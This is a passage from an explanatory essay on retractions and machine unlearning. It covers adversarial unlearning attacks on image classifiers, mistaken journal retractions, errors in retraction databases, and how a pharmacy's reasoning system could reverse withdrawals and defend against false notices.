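Approximate unlearning can seriously damage a model even when nobody intends harm. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) removed 25 pictures of deer from an image classifier. One approximate method lowered its accuracy from 91.5% to 66.8%, compared with 91.0% after retraining. They raised accuracy to 91.4% by training the damaged model further on the remaining pictures and on spare pictures similar to the deleted ones. The spare pictures contributed little, since every version of the longer repair reached at least 90.4%. They also came from the 30% of the original data that the developer had to hold back from the initial training. If this repair were used after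 a retraction, spare documents similar to the retracted one might contain the same error.

The largest losses of accuracy came from requests to remove data that the model had never trained on. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient ascent and two variants on image classifiers. Accuracy fell to as little as 3.6% on a task with ten classes, where guessing would give 10%, and to 0.4% on one with a thousand. Comparing each request with fingerprints of the training images could stop the attack, but a check strict enough to do so also rejected many valid requests.

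A better defence was to find the stored training picture closest to the submitted one and unlearn that instead. But the requester could still choose which genuine pictures to have unlearned. With ten pictures, the most harmful choice gave an error rate of 30.9% on the remaining training data, compared with 3.8% for an ordinary choice.

### Retractions issued by mistake

Publishers sometimes retract a sound paper by accident. In 2020, IOP Publishing retracted 23 papers for plagiarism and other problems, then reversed one retraction and apologised to the authors, as Retraction Watch's *23 becomes 22* (2020) reports. The *Journal of Human Reproductive Sciences* once retracted the wrong paper, which Retraction Watch had never seen before. Retraction Watch's *Publisher error leads to retraction, then reinstatement, in agriculture journal* describes a journal that reinstated one paper and retracted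 another by the same author.

A mistaken retraction can last for years. In 2011, Springer Nature retracted two papers by the physicist Max Planck, giving only "copyright violation" as the reason. It reinstated them in July 2026. Nobody had questioned the papers' integrity. According to The Scientist's *Max Planck’s Previously Retracted Papers Get Reinstated* (2026), the publisher blamed human error but could explain little more, because its records were limited and most of the people involved had left. The historian Yves Gingras, who drew attention to the case, still suspects that an automated process first flagged the papers.

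Databases can introduce errors even when the publisher's notice is right. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (Hauschke and Nazarovets, 2024) found that OpenAlex had received accurate information but reduced it to a single yes-or-no field, which marked some papers as retracted when they were not. The fault affected data from 22 December 2023 to 19 March 2024. OpenAlex fixed it, but anyone who had downloaded the data in those months still had to check their copy.

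### What a reversal needs

To reverse a withdrawal, the pharmacy needs the old conclusions, their justifications, and a record of which notice led to their withdrawal and why. A truth maintenance system already keeps the first two.

Switching the label back on and recomputing is better than restoring a backup from before the notice, because the backup loses any corrections made since. Suppose the pharmacy withdraws the label on Monday, finds a miscalculation in the step from the label to conclusion 5 on Tuesday, and learns on Wednesday that Monday's notice was false. Restoring Sunday's backup would bring back all twelve conclusions, including 5 and 11, which rest on the miscalculation. If the pharmacy instead removes the faulty justification, switches the label back on and recomputes, only the other ten return. Recomputing also removes any conclusion that held only because the label was missing.

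Publication records often have no way to show that a retraction was reversed. Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026) reports finding no term for reinstatement in any of six standard vocabularies for such records. In about a quarter of Crossref's retraction records, the notice has the same identifier as the paper, so a later correction cannot refer to the notice separately. Tesseract Academy proposes storing each status as a dated claim by a named register, in that register's own words. A reversal would then add a claim and leave the earlier one in place, much as Planck's papers now show both their 2011 withdrawal and 2026 reinstatement.

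Reversing a retraction is harder for a trained model. A developer who kept the old weights can return to them, but this also undoes every other removal since then. Otherwise the developer has to train the model on the document again. Some withdrawals should not be reversible. If the law requires a company to erase personal data, keeping a copy in case the request was a mistake would mean the data had not been erased.

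### Defences and their costs

The pharmacy can guard against forged notices by requiring digital signatures, which let it verify who issued a notice and that nobody has altered it. It also needs a rule about who may withdraw what, so that a journal, for example, can retract only its own papers. These checks would stop notices that language models invent, such as one in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* with an identifier ending in "xxxx". The checks would not have stopped IOP's mistake or the Planck retractions, because the publisher did issue those notices.

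Authentication has similar limits for trained models. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) examines systems in which several parties train a model without pooling their data. Ownership checks can stop fabricated and repeated requests in these systems, but they can't stop a participant from using valid contributions to learn about other people's data. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that requesters only name what they want removed and that the developer assemble the forget set. This prevents requesters from submitting doctored examples, but it would not stop the attack that Li and colleagues tested, in which the requests only named entities.

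The pharmacy could also wait for a second source to confirm each notice, but registers differ so often that this would delay or block many genuine notices. Tesseract Academy counted 80,705 papers marked as retracted in Crossref's own metadata, the Retraction Watch database, or both. A program that required both would take no action on 22,256 of them.

Another defence is to limit how many conclusions one notice can remove without a person's approval. With a limit of four, the notice against the label would go to a pharmacist, because five conclusions would lose their support. But an attacker could send separate notices against conclusions 4, 5 and 6, which would remove the same five even though no single notice removed more than two. The limit therefore has to apply to the total removed by all of one issuer's notices over a period. The limit also delays action on the most widely used faulty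 sources, where an error may do the most harm.

The effort spent checking a notice can instead depend on how many conclusions would be lost if it were false. Suppose 2% of notices are false and each needless withdrawal wastes an hour of work. Acting on a notice that removes five conclusions then wastes six minutes on average, so an hour-long check is not worthwhile. For a notice that removes 5,000, the expected loss is 100 hours. The program should count only the conclusions that would lose all their support, since re-derivation keeps the rest.

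The main objection to holds and checks is that most notices may well be genuine, and every delay leaves real errors in use. Retracted work already stays in use for a long time. Gracia took a random sample of papers retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex. Of these, 53% were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. Two days of checking would add little to delays like that, but could mean two more days of wrong doses if an agent would otherwise have acted at once. Someone who wanted to keep a faulty paper in use could also send enough false notices to hold up the genuine one in a queue.

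The pharmacy can treat each conclusion differently. If a notice casts doubt on a dose, the pharmacy can stop dispensing at that dose immediately, because a tenfold overdose is much worse than two days of phoning doctors. The kidney warning rests on the label alone now that the journal has retracted the dose paper. If losing a sound warning would do 19 times as much harm as keeping an unsupported one, the pharmacy should keep the warning while it checks the notice, provided the notice has more than a 5% chance of being false.
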